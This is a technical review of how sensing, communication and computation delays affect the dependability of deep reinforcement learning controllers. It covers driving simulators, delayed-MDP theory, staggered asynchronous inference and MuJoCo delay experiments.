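# The dependability of deep reinforcement learning controllers in real-time environments

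## How a learned controller works and what makes it dependable

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Engineers write the rule for doing this in devices as simple as a thermostat and as complicated as an aircraft's autopilot. A deep reinforcement learning controller, or learned controller for short, instead uses a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Researchers have built learned controllers for cars, robots and industrial plant. All of these keep moving while the network computes, so whether people can rely on the controller depends on how quickly its commands arrive as well as how good they are.

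### One control step of a simulated car

The Farama Foundation maintains HighwayEnv, a driving simulator in which one car drives along a straight motorway among other vehicles. Each step begins with an observation. *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.observation* defines the default observation as a table with a row for each of five vehicles. Each row holds five numbers: whether the vehicle is present, its position along and across the road, and its velocity in those two directions. The policy, a trained neural network that maps observations to actions, takes these 25 numbers as input. With the continuous controls described in the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, it outputs two numbers, the throttle and the steering angle.

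The simulator then calculates the car's motion. In the equations in the Farama Foundation's *Kinematics*, the throttle sets the acceleration, and the heading changes at the rate (v/l) sin β, where v is the speed, l is a fixed length for the vehicle, and β is an angle that grows with the steering angle. Because this rate increases with speed, a steering command that lasts slightly too long turns a fast car further off course than a slow one. Once the car and the traffic have moved, the simulator produces a new observation and the next step begins.

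The control period is the fixed time between one action and the next. In the Farama Foundation's *Highway*, the default is one second, during which the simulated world updates 15 times, so a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 30 metres between decisions. A robot that acts 50 times a second has a control period of 20 milliseconds.

Each step also produces a reward, a number that scores it. The car gets up to 0.4 for speed, rising linearly from 0 at 20 metres a second to 0.4 at 30. It gets up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and a collision subtracts 1. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. *An empirical investigation of the challenges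 of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal as finding the policy with the highest expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

*Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor Cooling System* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to find such a policy. The program starts with a network full of random numbers. It runs the simulated system for one episode, records every state, action and reward, and then adjusts the network to favour actions that turned out better than a second network, the critic, had predicted. It repeats this until the total reward stops rising. Engineers use a simulator because training on the physical machine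 would take a great many trials, some of them damaging. Afterwards they set the critic aside and freeze the policy, so its numbers no longer change and the reward no longer affects what the car does.

### A model in which the world waits

The MDP does not account for the time that a computation takes. Its transition probabilities apply the action to the same state the policy observed, as if no time had passed. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as taking turns: the world stands still while the agent chooses, and the agent then waits for the world to respond. They call such interaction turn-based. This is accurate for chess but not for driving. At 30 metres a second, a car with a delay of 0.3 seconds moves 9 metres between the observation and the moment the steering responds. If the vehicle ahead is doing 20 metres a second, the gap to it is by then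 3 metres shorter than it was in the observation.

Ramstedt and Pal write that researchers have dealt with the mismatch by pausing the simulator during action selection or by keeping the computation so short that the mismatch hardly matters. An ordinary simulator automatically waits for the next action. A physical system does not pause, so somebody must decide what it does when no action is ready. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) proposes a preset default behaviour for those moments. Delay can also change how actions rank. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) point out that a perfect action one moment too late may be far worse than an adequate one on time.

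The standard model can still be useful when delay does little harm. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), who built a real-time version of HighwayEnv, list three such conditions in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*: the delay is negligible for the task, the environment changes slowly, or the agent can adapt to elapsed time. The turn-based MDP is an approximation whose error depends on how much the environment changes before the action takes effect. Delayed MDPs are a family of models that address this error by including the delay.

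### Latency, jitter and deadlines

Latency is the time from a change in the world to the action that responds to it. Su and colleagues trace it to sensing, communication, computation and actuation. A camera has to capture a frame and other software has to find the vehicles in it, messages have to travel between programs, the neural network has to compute an action, and the brakes have to build up pressure. There is also a delay when an event happens just after one observation, because it isn't detected until the next one.

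The network may account for little of the total delay. In the game-playing agents that Muppidi and colleagues tested, the policy network alone took roughly 2 milliseconds, while the shortest search they added to it took about 110 milliseconds. He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Going from perception to decision took 521.91 milliseconds on average, during which a vehicle moving at 40 miles an hour travels more than 9 metres. Passing messages between programs took 369.45 of those milliseconds.

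Timing the network alone can therefore understate the delay. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a large driving model, DriveVA, against a deadline of 1.2 seconds per plan. With the vehicle parked, the model's median computing time met the deadline. On the test track, the median time from the newest camera frame to the finished plan was 1.50 seconds. Neither this study nor He and Shi's tested a reinforcement learning policy, but such a policy in a real car would run in the same kind of pipeline.

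Jitter is the variation in latency from one step to the next. Some of it comes from ordinary programming habits. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of code that requests memory while it runs, which is common in research software and makes timing unpredictable. Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, list other causes, including the number of objects in the scene, the state of the hardware and other programs running on the same chip. The effect of the number of objects suggests that perception will often be slowest in dense traffic, where there is least time to spare.

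A deadline is the latest moment at which an action is still useful or safe, and on the road it changes with the situation. Suppose a car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres a second, and braking can reduce that speed by 5 metres a second every second. The car needs 10 metres to slow to the speed of the one ahead. It can wait 2 seconds before braking if the gap is 30 metres, but only 0.2 seconds if the gap is 12 metres. A policy that acts once a second may miss the shorter deadline.

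Engineers distinguish soft deadlines from hard ones. A result that misses a soft deadline still has some use, but one that misses a hard deadline may be useless or disastrous. In *Real-Time Systems*, Bettati defines a deadline as hard whenever the designer must prove that the job never misses it. Emergency braking has a hard deadline, but such a proof isn't feasible for present driving computers. Yano and Azumi explain that a guaranteed upper bound on computing time is far too pessimistic to use, while the longest measured time plus a margin can still fall short of the true worst case. They conclude that rare misses cannot be ruled out, and that safety has to come from a fallback such as an automatic emergency stop.

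### Dependability and average reward

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". It also gives a criterion that is easier to apply, which is that failures must be no more frequent and no more severe than is acceptable. Dependability covers five properties: reliability (continuity of correct service), availability (readiness for correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences), integrity (absence of improper alterations) and maintainability (ability to be repaired). A system can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, a car that stops on the hard shoulder at every odd sensor reading may be safe, but it is often unavailable. The paper also classes a late result as a timing failure, so a controller that delivers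 the correct steering angle too late has failed.

Average reward, the usual score in reinforcement learning research, does not show how often a controller crashes. For example, under HighwayEnv's speed and collision terms, before the simulator rescales them, policy A drives at 30 metres a second and scores 0.4 a step, or 16 over a 40-second run. Policy B drives at 25 metres a second and scores 8. If A crashes in one run out of a hundred, or about once in every 67 minutes of driving, and each crash replaces that run's reward with a penalty of 1, A still averages 15.83, almost twice as much as B. The penalty would have to exceed 784 for B to score higher, and even then A's crashes would have to be counted separately to find how often they happen.

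Su and colleagues avoid the problem by separating hard objectives, such as safety, which the system must guarantee, from soft objectives, such as comfort or efficiency, which a designer may trade away when necessary. With a single reward total, a policy can sacrifice a hard objective to do better on a soft one.

### Three difficulties and how they meet

Late action is one of three difficulties that stand between a high score and a dependable controller. The others are distribution shift and verification.

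Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it meets in use. The MDP excludes such shifts because it assumes a stationary environment, one whose transition and reward functions never change, as *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains. Engineers call the shift between a training simulator and the physical system the sim-to-real gap. In HighwayEnv, for instance, the surrounding vehicles all follow the same programmed model of driver behaviour by default, unlike real drivers. An out-of-distribution observation is a single input unlike those the policy met in training. The network still outputs a throttle and a steering angle for it, but training gave no feedback on whether those outputs were good.

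Verification means showing that the closed loop (the policy and the system it steers) meets its requirements in all the conditions that matter. An inspector can't look up the line of code that makes a learned controller brake, because the behaviour is spread across all the network's parameters. Testing covers only the conditions that occur during the test. At 50 actions a second, a delay that affects one step in a million occurs about every five and a half hours. A short test will probably miss it, but it will happen every day in a fleet of cars.

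Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list nine obstacles to real-world use, and they treat delays in sensors and actuators as separate from the need to compute actions quickly and the need to respect safety constraints. In a moving car, these problems are hard to separate. Su and colleagues argue that a rare delay often reaches the policy as an out-of-distribution observation. Suppose the car drifts left and the policy steers right, but the command arrives late, when the car has drifted further. The correction then stays on too long, and the car swings across the lane at an angle that never occurred in delay-free training. The next observation is unfamiliar, so the next action is less trustworthy even if it arrives on time. The harm can set in abruptly. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated neural-network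 drivers went from near-perfect driving to frequent crashes between 100 and 200 milliseconds of added delay.

HighwayEnv's default table has no column for the age of the data, so a stale observation can look normal. A monitor that checks only for unusual inputs would raise the alarm after the car had begun to swing, not when the delay occurred.

Designers can train a policy to allow for the worst delay, but Su and colleagues note that such a policy has to drive slowly and brake early even when everything is running on time, because nobody can predict how long a particular delay will last. Delays also weaken verification, since a proof that assumes the car responds instantly may not hold for a car that responds late.

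### Why engineers use learned controllers at all

In classical control, an engineer writes equations for the machine, designs a controller for them, and can often prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its target after a disturbance. A learned controller lacks such a proof. The classical proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the equations describe it accurately, and many classical methods assume that effects are proportional to causes and that the machine's behaviour does not change over time.

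Montana and colleagues study a case where those assumptions fail. A submarine's reactor normally shuts down if it loses a coolant pump, and the vessel loses that power. The alternative is to let the coolant circulate by itself, as hot liquid rises and cool liquid sinks. However, the flow then changes as the submarine tilts, and good equations for it are hard to write. The team trained a policy on a simplified simulation of the cooling loop with eight heaters, and the policy kept the temperature below the limit from all the starting conditions they tried.

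Montana and colleagues acknowledge that model-based methods can do better wherever a usable model exists. Their own policy still needed a simulator that resembles the real plant, but it did not need a set of equations that an engineer could solve. Learned controllers are therefore most attractive for the machines that are hardest to analyse, which are also the ones for which a proof is hardest to obtain.

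### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Theory can establish how much a given delay degrades the performance of even the best possible policy, within the theorist's chosen model. Simulation experiments can measure how fast a particular policy gets worse as delay grows or conditions change, because the experimenter can vary one thing at a time and crashes do no damage. Only trials on physical systems can test whether those results hold with real sensors, motors and jitter, though such trials are usually short. Formal verification checks whether a property holds for every state in a stated set, including states that no test ever reached. Failure-rate estimates show how often failures occur, which is the form of evidence that Avižienis and colleagues' criterion requires. Tests of shields and backup controllers start from the assumption that the policy will sometimes fail, and check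 whether the rest of the system can step in before the deadline.

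## What theory says about acting late

In theory, how much reward a policy loses to a delay, if it makes the best possible use of the information it has, depends mainly on how long the delay lasts and how predictable the world is in the meantime. In a perfectly predictable world, the policy need not lose any reward, although a policy that achieves this may be hard to learn.

### A fixed delay

Suppose every observation reaches the policy D steps late. At step t, the policy receives the state from step t − D and has to choose an action without seeing the current state. An ordinary MDP has the Markov property, which means the current state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. A delayed state lacks this property because the outcome also depends on the actions sent since then. If a car was drifting left 100 milliseconds ago, the best response now depends on whether the policy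 has already steered right.

State augmentation supplies the missing information. The policy receives the old state together with the D actions chosen since:

x(t) = (s(t − D), a(t − D), …, a(t − 1))

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) credits Altman and Nain (1992) and Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003) with showing that this turns the delayed problem into an ordinary MDP. An optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the delayed problem, so an optimal policy still exists and standard algorithms can search for it.

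Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht also proved that it makes no difference where the delay occurs, as Liotet reports in the doctoral thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A controller with a two-step sensor delay and a three-step actuator delay faces the same problem as one with a five-step sensor delay.

Augmentation enlarges the state space. With |S| states, |A| actions and a delay of D steps, there are |S| × |A|^D augmented states. If there are 10 possible actions and the delay is 5 steps, that is 100,000 times as many states. The problem is less obvious with continuous controls, but it remains. In HighwayEnv, a delay of five steps adds only ten numbers to the policy's input, two for each pending action, but training has to cover the possible combinations of those numbers with everything the car might observe.

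Many of the extra states are redundant. In a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one outcome, the policy could compute the exact present state by applying the pending actions to the old state in order. It should respond the same way to any two action sequences that lead to the same present state. Lee, Kim and Han (2026) prove in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* that merging such cases leaves no more states than the original problem had and loses no reward. When outcomes are random, the same calculation gives only a probability for each possible present state. Merging similar cases then loses some reward, and the paper gives an upper limit on the loss.

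Liotet formally proves what researchers had assumed, that a longer delay lowers the best achievable return. The loss comes from randomness in the environment, since the best return in a deterministic environment is the same with or without the delay.

The effect of a small amount of randomness is harder to quantify. Liotet cites a 2009 result by Walsh and colleagues about a policy that acts on its best guess of the present state. If every action has one outcome with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the loss in discounted return is at most γεR/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward in a step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.02 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 198. No policy can collect more than 100 in such a problem, so the bound is uninformative even though each action has its expected outcome at least 98% of the time.

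### A delay that varies

Delays in real systems vary over time. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, measured the WiFi delays between a flying robot and the computer that controlled it, and defined a random-delay MDP to model varying delays. Its state consists of the latest observation to arrive, the last K actions, the observation delay and the action delay, where K is the largest possible total delay. The model counts delays in whole steps and rounds up, so with 20-millisecond steps, a 21-millisecond delay counts as two steps.

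The observation delay can grow by only one step at a time, because when nothing new arrives, the policy reuses its last observation, which is now one step older. The delay can shrink by several steps at once when a much newer observation arrives.

Including the delays in the state lets the policy determine which of its actions the observation already reflects. Suppose the last three commands were left, left and right. If the observation is one step old, it is missing only the move to the right. If it is three steps old, it is missing all three moves, so the same observation implies a different current position for the car. An agent that cannot observe the delay receives the same input in both cases and must respond the same way. This makes the problem partially observable, meaning that the policy's input leaves out something that affects what happens next.

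Ramstedt and colleagues note that the last K actions alone are enough to restore the Markov property in some delayed environments, but that an agent can do much better when it also knows the delays. It can then model delays that depend on earlier delays, as when a congested network stays congested for a while, and can work out during training which action earned which reward. Liotet calls unobserved delays anonymous, and in 2023 knew of no reinforcement learning research on anonymous observation or action delays.

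A time stamp on each camera frame is enough to calculate the observation delay. The action delay takes more work, because the actuator has to report when it applied each command.

Lee, Kim and colleagues propose an agent that does not need to know each delay. It holds every observation until it reaches the maximum possible age, and only then uses it. This turns the random delay into a fixed one, so ordinary state augmentation works again. The only timing information the agent needs is the order of the observations and the maximum delay.

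The drawback is that every action is as late as the worst one. If the delay is usually one step of 20 milliseconds but can reach ten steps, a car travelling at 30 metres a second always acts on a position 6 metres behind its true one, instead of 0.6 metres most of the time. The method also needs a maximum that the delay never exceeds. Yano and Azumi concluded that, for current driving computers, nobody can supply a maximum that is both safe and usable.

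### Computing while the world moves

Augmentation suits delays in sensors and networks, where the controller knows what it has sent. Delay caused by the policy's own computation needs a different treatment. Ramstedt and Pal give the agent exactly one step to choose an action, and let the environment move during that step. The state and the action then change together:

P(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s, a)

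Here p gives the probabilities of the environment's next state s′ while the current action a is being applied. Meanwhile, the policy π computes the next action a′ using only the old state s and the action a. Ramstedt and Pal prove that this model is equivalent to an MDP with a fixed delay of one step, so the earlier results apply to it too.

The model fits best when computing an action takes exactly one step. If a network needs 2 milliseconds and the step lasts 20, the action is ready 18 milliseconds before it is applied. A designer can shorten the step to avoid this delay, though Ramstedt and Pal warn that existing algorithms may learn less well with shorter steps.

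Real-time interaction also makes learning harder. The action the policy is choosing does not affect the current reward or the next state, because the previous action is still being applied. An algorithm that estimates the value of each action therefore needs two updates instead of one to connect an action with its effect. When Ramstedt and Pal ran soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, on simulated robots, it did worse in real time than in the turn-based versions of the same tasks. Training may therefore fail to find an optimal policy even when one exists, and researchers have designed algorithms specifically for training under delay.

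Another problem is that state augmentation is unavailable for policies that take longer than one step to compute an action, which are the ones that most need it. Suppose a policy needs five steps, and a new computation starts at every step. When a computation starts, the four before it are still running, so their actions are still unknown. Liotet points out that the augmented state then has gaps, and excludes this case by assuming that the policy finishes within one step.

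*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general model in which actions and observations are separate events on a shared clock. Either can happen without the other, and the clock keeps running while the agent computes. The model is meant to make the disadvantage of taking longer visible during training. The paper does not claim that it can describe anything an augmented model cannot.

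Li and colleagues show the effect of ignoring deliberation time during training with a toy task that has a deadline. The agent first chooses one of five levels of deliberation, and the slower levels give more accurate answers. They trained one policy in a version where deliberation took no time and another where it counted against the deadline, then tested both with the deadline in force. The first policy picked the slowest level in 93.6% of episodes and timed out in 79.0%. The second never timed out, and it succeeded in 46.7% of episodes, compared with 16.1% for the first. The exact figures depend on the deadlines they chose, but the cause is general: the first policy's training did not reward saving time.

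### Three sources of lost reward

*Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, by Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, covers policies slower than one step. It measures performance by regret, which is the reward that an ideal policy would have collected by acting at every step, minus the reward that the agent actually collected. Three times enter the formulas:

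- τ_M is the average length of an environment step.
- τ_θ is the inference time, which the policy needs to compute one action.
- τ_I is the average time between one of the agent's own actions and the next.

When the agent does not supply an action for a step, a default behaviour takes over, such as repeating the last command or doing nothing. Riemer and colleagues prove that the regret over a total time τ is the sum of three parts, due to learning, inaction and delay. They also work out how large each part can get in the worst environment. The formulas hold up to a constant factor, so they show how regret grows but do not predict the score on a particular task.

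**Learning** causes a loss at least on the order of √(τ/τ_I). The agent has taken τ/τ_I actions of its own by time τ, and some of them were bad because it was still exploring. Steps under the default behaviour do not count, since the default is fixed. The square root grows more slowly than τ, so the average loss per second shrinks towards zero.

This last point applies only to an agent that keeps learning from every action. Any fault that training left in a frozen policy keeps reducing reward at the same rate for as long as the policy runs.

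The loss from **inaction** is on the order of (τ/τ_I) × (τ_I − τ_M)/τ_M. The second factor is the number of default steps between two of the agent's actions, so the whole expression is the total number of default steps. The proof uses an environment where any action by the agent leads to a state with reward 1, and the default always leads to a state with reward 0.

Most real defaults are less harmful than that. Holding the steering still for 80 milliseconds does little damage on a straight road and more on a bend. But where the default is bad, further training cannot remove the loss, because the agent has no control over the steps in which the default applies.

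The loss from delay is at least on the order of (τ/τ_I) × E[1 − p^k], where k is the inference time in environment steps, rounded up, and E is the average over possible inference times. The environment's predictability is measured by p, the probability of the most likely next state for the state and action where that probability is lowest. In a deterministic environment, p is 1 and delay causes no loss.

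This formula counts only the agent's own actions, so it doesn't matter how good the default is. The proof uses a long ring of states in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for naming the state it is in. At each step the environment stays in the same state with probability p and otherwise moves to the next one, whatever the agent does. An agent that names the state it saw k steps ago is right with probability p^k.

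The formula overstates the loss for long delays. If p is 0.98 and the delay is 100 steps, the environment has probably advanced by a state or two. An agent that allows for this is right about 27% of the time, compared with the 13% that the formula gives.

The measure p is also crude, because a single unpredictable situation anywhere in the environment sets its value. In a world with continuous positions and a little noise, each exact next position has almost no chance of occurring, so p is close to 0. Riemer and colleagues therefore give a tighter version that groups states with the same best action. A gust that moves a car by a centimetre then affects the measure only if it changes how the car should steer.

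### An example with numbers

For example, a policy that needs 100 milliseconds to compute an action takes five environment steps of 20 milliseconds each. A sequential agent, which finishes one computation before it starts the next, therefore acts once every five steps and uses the default behaviour for the other four. If five copies of the policy run at once, with their starts staggered by 20 milliseconds, an action is ready at every step and the default is never needed. Each action is still based on an observation five steps old, so if p is 0.98, the delay factor is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096.

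| In each second of 50 steps | One process | Five staggered processes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own actions | 10 | 50 |
| Steps left to the default | 40 | 0 |
| Age of the observation behind each action | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Delay term (own actions × 0.096) | about 1 | about 4.8 |

If each step can earn a reward of 1, the agent loses up to about 41 of the 50 points available each second with one process, and about 4.8 with five. The delay term is larger with five processes because the agent acts on steps that the inaction term counted as total losses with one process. These totals are only illustrative, because the two worst cases come from different environments and the constants are unknown.

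The example also shows that the learning term matters little in the long run. Over an hour, the sequential agent takes 36,000 actions, the square root of which is about 190, and leaves 144,000 steps to the default.

### How staggering works

The copies have to start at different times. If all five started together, they would finish together, and four of the five actions would go to waste. Inference times also vary, so copies that start evenly spaced soon lose that spacing. Riemer and colleagues give two algorithms for keeping the copies staggered.

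*Maximum-time staggering* records the longest inference time so far. A copy that finishes early holds its action until that much time has passed. If a computation takes longer than this maximum, the other copies pause briefly to restore the spacing. Actions then come out at regular intervals, and the number of copies needed is the longest inference time divided by the environment step, rounded up.

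*Expected-time staggering* spaces the copies by the average inference time, and the waiting gradually disappears as the estimate of that average stabilizes. It needs fewer copies, but the time between actions varies, which makes the task harder to learn.

Suppose that inference takes 100 milliseconds on average and 300 at worst. Maximum-time staggering then needs 15 copies, and every action is 300 milliseconds old. Expected-time staggering needs five, and its actions are 100 milliseconds old on average. Both maximum-time staggering and the agent that holds every observation until its maximum age act on older information to keep their timing regular.

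Another option, common in slow robot policies, is action chunking, where the policy outputs several actions at once and the controller carries them out in turn. This can also fill the gaps between computations, but the later actions in a chunk are based on old observations too. Riemer and colleagues add that chunking makes learning harder, because a policy with 10 possible actions has 100,000 possible chunks of five.

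### The Game Boy experiments

Riemer and colleagues tested staggering on a simulated Game Boy that ran at its normal speed of about 60 frames a second, without pausing for the agent. When no action was ready, the simulator pressed no button. The policies ran on ordinary processors, with one core per copy.

A sequential agent with one million parameters could act every 5 frames. With 10 million parameters it acted every 8 frames, and with 100 million every 70, or about once every 1.2 seconds. At one billion parameters the delay was about 596 frames, or ten seconds.

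In *Pokémon Blue*, a role-playing game that waits for the player, the agents worked through 295 battles and, in a separate test, 93 attempts to catch wild creatures. With 100 million parameters, the staggered agent got further than the sequential one in the same time. Progress per button press did not differ significantly, so staggering made the agent faster but not more skilled. Smaller networks gained less. The game can take up to 17 frames to respond to a button, so acting every 5 or 8 frames is already fast enough.

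In *Tetris*, pieces keep falling while the agent computes its next move, and a piece that lands in the wrong place stays there. Sequential agents with a million parameters or more did no better than random play. Staggered agents scored much higher, even with the delay of a billion-parameter network.

Atari games showed the effect of predictability. Staggered agents beat the human score in *Krull*, whose environment is predictable, despite a considerable delay, but they struggled to reach the human level in *Boxing*, where the opponent moves at random, with a delay of only three frames (50 milliseconds). Staggering had removed the inaction in both games, so the difference is consistent with the delay term, which depends on how much can change before an action takes effect.

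The *Tetris* and Atari results isolate the effect of timing, but they do not show that a billion-parameter network would learn to play well. In *Tetris*, the researchers trained a small network every time and gave it the delay and inaction they had measured for each larger size. They followed a similar procedure for Atari.

The hardware requirement is also high. The number of copies grows in proportion to the inference time, so a delay of 596 frames requires about 600 copies, each on its own core, which would be difficult to fit in a car. In *Pokémon* and *Tetris* the agents stayed well below human level, and Riemer and colleagues suspect that more skilled play would suffer more from the delay.

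### Average loss and rare accidents

All of these results concern total or average reward. The bounds on learning and delay are lower bounds on the loss in the worst environment, so they can show that a controller is too slow for such an environment. But a small bound is not evidence that a particular trained policy is safe, because a badly trained policy can lose far more than the bound.

The proofs also leave out irreversible harm. In the ring of states, an agent that names the wrong state loses one point and tries again at the next step, but a car that steers the wrong way may not get another try. Riemer and colleagues warn that acting on old states can be unsafe in a stochastic environment. As another line of research, they suggest making the default behaviour safe to rely on.

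Jitter can make a controller less safe even as it lowers the average loss. Suppose two computers both take 100 milliseconds on average, and each runs enough staggered copies to avoid inaction. One always takes exactly 100 milliseconds, while the other takes 20 milliseconds nine times out of ten and 820 milliseconds the tenth time. With p at 0.98, the delay factor is 0.096 for the steady computer and 0.074 for the erratic one, because the many fast actions more than make up for the few slow ones.

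The erratic computer is better by this measure, but a tenth of its actions are based on an observation 820 milliseconds old. A car moving at 30 metres a second travels almost 25 metres in that time. Even if the average is good, the car may hit a stopped vehicle when the command to brake is one of those late actions.

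## Simulation experiments with delayed signals

Theoretical results bound what the best possible policy can achieve under delay, but training may not find that policy. Simulation experiments measure how well training works in practice. The experimenter takes a standard benchmark, delays every observation or action by a chosen number of steps, and trains a policy under those conditions. The policy's score is then compared with that of a policy trained without delay.

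### The common design

Most of these experiments use simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, Ant has four, and Humanoid has arms as well as legs. The policy controls the joints and earns reward mainly for moving forward.

Raw scores differ a great deal between bodies, so Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays*, put them on a common scale:

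normalised score = (delayed policy − random policy) / (delay-free policy − random policy)

Scores are scaled so that random actions score 0 and the delay-free policy scores 1. The delay-free policy comes from its own training run and may be far from optimal, so a policy trained with delays can score higher. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming body, one delayed policy scored 2.52.

Researchers count delay in steps, but the length of a step varies between simulated environments. In the versions that Lee and colleagues used, a step lasts 50 milliseconds in Ant and HalfCheetah, 15 in Humanoid, and 8 in Hopper and Walker2d. A delay of 25 steps is therefore 1.25 seconds in Ant but only 0.2 seconds in Hopper.

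In 2018, researchers delayed Atari-playing agents by up to 333 milliseconds. The real-world RL suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, tests latency by delivering each action some steps late, and throughput by making the agent hold each action for several steps. By 2024, Wu and colleagues had tested delays of 5, 25 and 50 steps.

Plain state augmentation, which gives the policy its last observation and the actions taken since, performed poorly in these experiments. On Ant, it scored 0.07 with a delay of 25 steps and only 0.18 even when the delay never exceeded 5 steps. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so in theory the delay would not reduce an optimal policy's reward. The agent lost reward because it failed to learn such a policy.

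### Learning with the help of a shorter delay

Wu and colleagues make learning easier by training the critic, the network that predicts reward, with a shorter delay than the policy. Every observation arrives eventually, so the training program can reconstruct from its records what the policy would have received with a delay of 5 steps, or with none. The critic learns quickly from these fresher observations because it has far fewer pending actions to deal with. The program then adjusts the 25-step policy towards the actions that the critic rates highly. In use, the policy still acts on observations that are 25 steps old.

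The new method raised the score on Ant from 0.07 to 0.66, on HalfCheetah from 0.04 to 0.71 and on Walker2d from 0.12 to 0.72. Humanoid, which has many more joints, reached only 0.25. On Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up, plain augmentation learned nothing useful beyond 20 steps of delay, while the new method still worked at 50.

The critic's delay was zero in these tests, so the method is closely related to belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL), which Kim and colleagues published in 2023. BPQL scored higher than the method on HalfCheetah and Hopper and lower on the other seven tasks.

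The approach's weakness is that the critic's estimates assume fresher information than the policy will have. This does no harm in a deterministic environment, but the estimates are too high when outcomes are random, and assuming a delay between zero and the true one may then work better. In noisy versions of the tasks with a 50-step delay, Wu and colleagues found that the best value was 4 steps for Ant, 2 for HalfCheetah and 0 for Humanoid, with no pattern that would let a designer predict it. Using the best value improved the score by 16% on Ant and by 5% or less on the other tasks.

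Noise in the actions can also make long delays more harmful. Wikman, Proutiere and Broman (2026), in *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays*, trained BPQL on HalfCheetah at several fixed delays, with and without random action noise. Without noise, the average return fell from 8,159 at 3 steps to 6,027 at 6, then hardly changed, and was still 5,774 at 21. With noise equal to 20% of each control's range, it fell from 4,929 to 3,192 and then to 1,776 at the same delays. A test in a noiseless simulator can therefore make a long delay look much less harmful than it would be on a machine that moves imprecisely.

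### Forecasting the present state

A designer can train a second network to predict the present state from the list of pending actions. The policy then takes this prediction as its input instead of the list, as if there were no delay.

The obvious way to do this is one step at a time. The network predicts the next state from the last observed state and the first pending action, feeds that prediction back in with the second action, and so on up to the present. Each prediction inherits the errors of the ones before it. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) gives a bound on the total error after Δ steps:

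ε × (L^Δ − 1) / (L − 1)

Here ε is the largest error in a single prediction, and L measures how much a small difference between two states can grow in one step. If L is 1.1, the bound is about 11 times ε after 8 steps, 200 times after 32, and 2 million times after 128. If L is below 1, differences shrink and the bound levels off.

The paper instead uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict all the missing states at once. No prediction depends on an earlier one, so errors do not build up from one to the next. The table compares the transformer's normalised scores with the best score among the six rival methods.

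| Delay | HalfCheetah: forecaster / best rival | Hopper: forecaster / best rival | Walker2d: forecaster / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 0.35 / 0.44 | 0.77 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 1.07 |
| 32 steps | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.89 | 0.64 / 0.37 |
| 128 steps | 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.09 | 0.40 / 0.11 |

The forecaster lost on all three bodies at a delay of 8 steps but won on all three at 128. Its computing time stayed at about 4 milliseconds, while that of one step-by-step method rose from 1.1 milliseconds at 8 steps to 15 at 128. Fifteen milliseconds would be almost two control periods on Hopper, so that method would add to the delay it was meant to correct.

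The result at 128 steps, a delay of 6.4 seconds for HalfCheetah, is less impressive than it looks because a running gait, unlike traffic, repeats itself. In a deterministic simulator, a policy can probably keep the gait going with very little recent information.

The forecaster also needs information that a physical system may not have. It learned from recordings made without delay. When the researchers instead trained it from scratch during the delayed task, the scores at 32 steps fell to about 0.1 on all three bodies. Its input also includes the reward for each missing step. A simulator can supply these rewards immediately, but if a robot's reward depends on its speed, the reward is not available until the speed measurement arrives.

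### Treating every delay as the longest one

Random delays can deliver observations in the wrong order. The conservative agent of Lee and colleagues restores the order by holding every observation until its age equals the longest possible delay. Suppose that delay is three steps, and the observations from steps 1, 2 and 3 arrive at steps 3, 5 and 4. The agent uses them in the right order, at steps 4, 5 and 6.

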